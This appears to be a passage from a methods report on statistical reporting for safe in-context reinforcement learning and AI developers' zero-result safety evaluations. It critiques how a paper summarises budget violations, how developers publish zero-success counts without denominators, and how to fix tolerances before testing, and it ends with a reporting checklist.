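Printing the best mean in bold makes the problem worse, because some method always comes first and its result is partly luck, as it is for the best of many tuned settings. An agent that stands still can also get the bold type for the lowest safety cost. It would be more informative to report each method's paired difference from a baseline chosen in advance, with an interval corrected for multiple comparisons.

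### Rewriting a published claim

In the paper that introduced safe in-context reinforcement learning, Moeini and colleagues write that maximum episode costs track the budget, "with nearly all episodes respecting the specified budget". For each budget, the figure they cite plots the highest episode cost in a deployment, averaged over the test tasks, so it doesn't show how many episodes stayed within the budget.

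The average of the highest costs is a poor guide to the share of episodes that stay within budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent runs for 50 episodes in each of 16 mazes. If the highest cost is 2 in twelve mazes and 12 in the other four, the average is 4.5, which is within budget, but anywhere from 4 to 200 of the 800 episodes could be violations. If instead every maze had one episode with a cost of 12 and 49 with no cost, the average would be 12, far over budget, although 98% of episodes stayed within it.

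According to the appendix, the agent ran with 100 budgets in each environment, with values between 1 and 10 in SafeDarkRoom. A deployment has 50 episodes in SafeDarkRoom and 20 in the other environments. The bands are standard errors, but Moeini and colleagues don't state what unit they were computed over, how many test tasks these figures cover or how many training runs there were. An earlier version of the paper gives 16 test tasks. If none of 16 test mazes produced a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of new mazes that produce one would still be 17%.

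The figure supports a more modest claim, namely that the highest episode cost in a deployment, averaged over the test tasks, follows the budget. For the original claim, the researchers would have to count violations. With invented numbers, it might read:

> We ran one trained agent in 16 new mazes from the edge-heavy generator, with 100 deployments of 50 episodes in each maze and budgets from 1 to 10. It exceeded its budget in 1,600 of 80,000 episodes (2.0%; 95% interval 0.3% to 4.1%, computed by resampling whole mazes). All violations occurred in five mazes. In the worst maze, it exceeded its budget in 700 of 5,000 episodes (14%).

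Readers can then decide whether this counts as "nearly all". Nearly all episodes were free of violations, but nearly a third of the mazes had some.

### Developers' reports of zero

Large AI developers also publish zeros that are hard to interpret. In October 2026, Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, reviewed zero and near-zero results from eight developers, using documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Three of the selected results include a count. The last column below adds the 95% upper bound that would follow if the units were independent:

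| Model | Successes | Unit | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Challenges, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

The bounds aren't comparable, because the first concerns single attempts and the other two concern challenges solved at least once. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Singh warns against simply treating these counts as independent trials.

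For Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the selected claim has no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reports a self-harm defect rate of 0% for Phi-4-Mini without giving the number of tests or a rounding rule. If the figure is rounded to a whole percentage, it could mean four failures in 1,000 tests. Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral among 50 news posts.

The review selected one claim per developer, preferring the earliest suitable document with a count. It therefore can't show how often developers omit denominators, and a developer who omitted one from the selected claim may have given it elsewhere.

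### Fixing the tolerance before the test

Judging whether a result is good enough takes a standard as well as a count and an upper bound. If developers choose the standard after seeing the result, they can always pick one that the result meets. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, September 2026) presents a protocol that fixes the standard first. Zhu and Chang tested a method for detecting faults in a simulated decision-making policy with 24 components, under three levels of demand, partly to find out how often the method reports a fault in a component that has none.

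Before the test, the testers set a tolerance of 20% for the upper 95% limit on the share of components with a false report. They found no false reports in 20 components, which gives a limit of 13.9%, so the method passed. A single false report would have raised the limit to 21.6%, and the method would have failed. Testers should calculate these limits in advance, because some planned tests are too small for a method to pass even with a perfect result.

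Zhu and Chang base the upper limit on the number of components rather than the roughly 3.5 million simulated episodes, because the episodes aren't independent. They also report that of 72 planned combinations of component and demand level, 55 had enough fault-free data and 54 remained usable in the comparison. Four components dropped out entirely. If the method had made false reports on all four, the result would have been 4 of 24 components, with an upper limit of 34%, well above the tolerance. The pass therefore applies only to components with enough data.

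For each type of result, Zhu and Chang state a conclusion that readers shouldn't draw from it. Meeting the 20% tolerance, for instance, doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%. They chose 20% for this experiment and don't propose it as a general standard. For a safe agent, the tolerance should be based on how much harm users will accept.

### What to report

A report on a safe learning agent should state:

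- Target population: the task generator, budgets and deployment length that the result covers, and whether it concerns one trained agent or a training method.
- Unit: what counts as one independent result, and the numbers of tasks, deployments per task and training runs.
- Counts: the number of violations and the denominator beside every rate, separately for each budget.
- Interval method: its name, its confidence level, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
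- Worst tasks: the results for each task, with the highest violation rates and costs easy to find.
- Exclusions: every planned run that crashed or that the tester left out, with the reason, and the violation rate if all of them had been violations.
- Stopping rule: the tolerance and test size fixed in advance, any later extension, and all earlier tests of the same agent.
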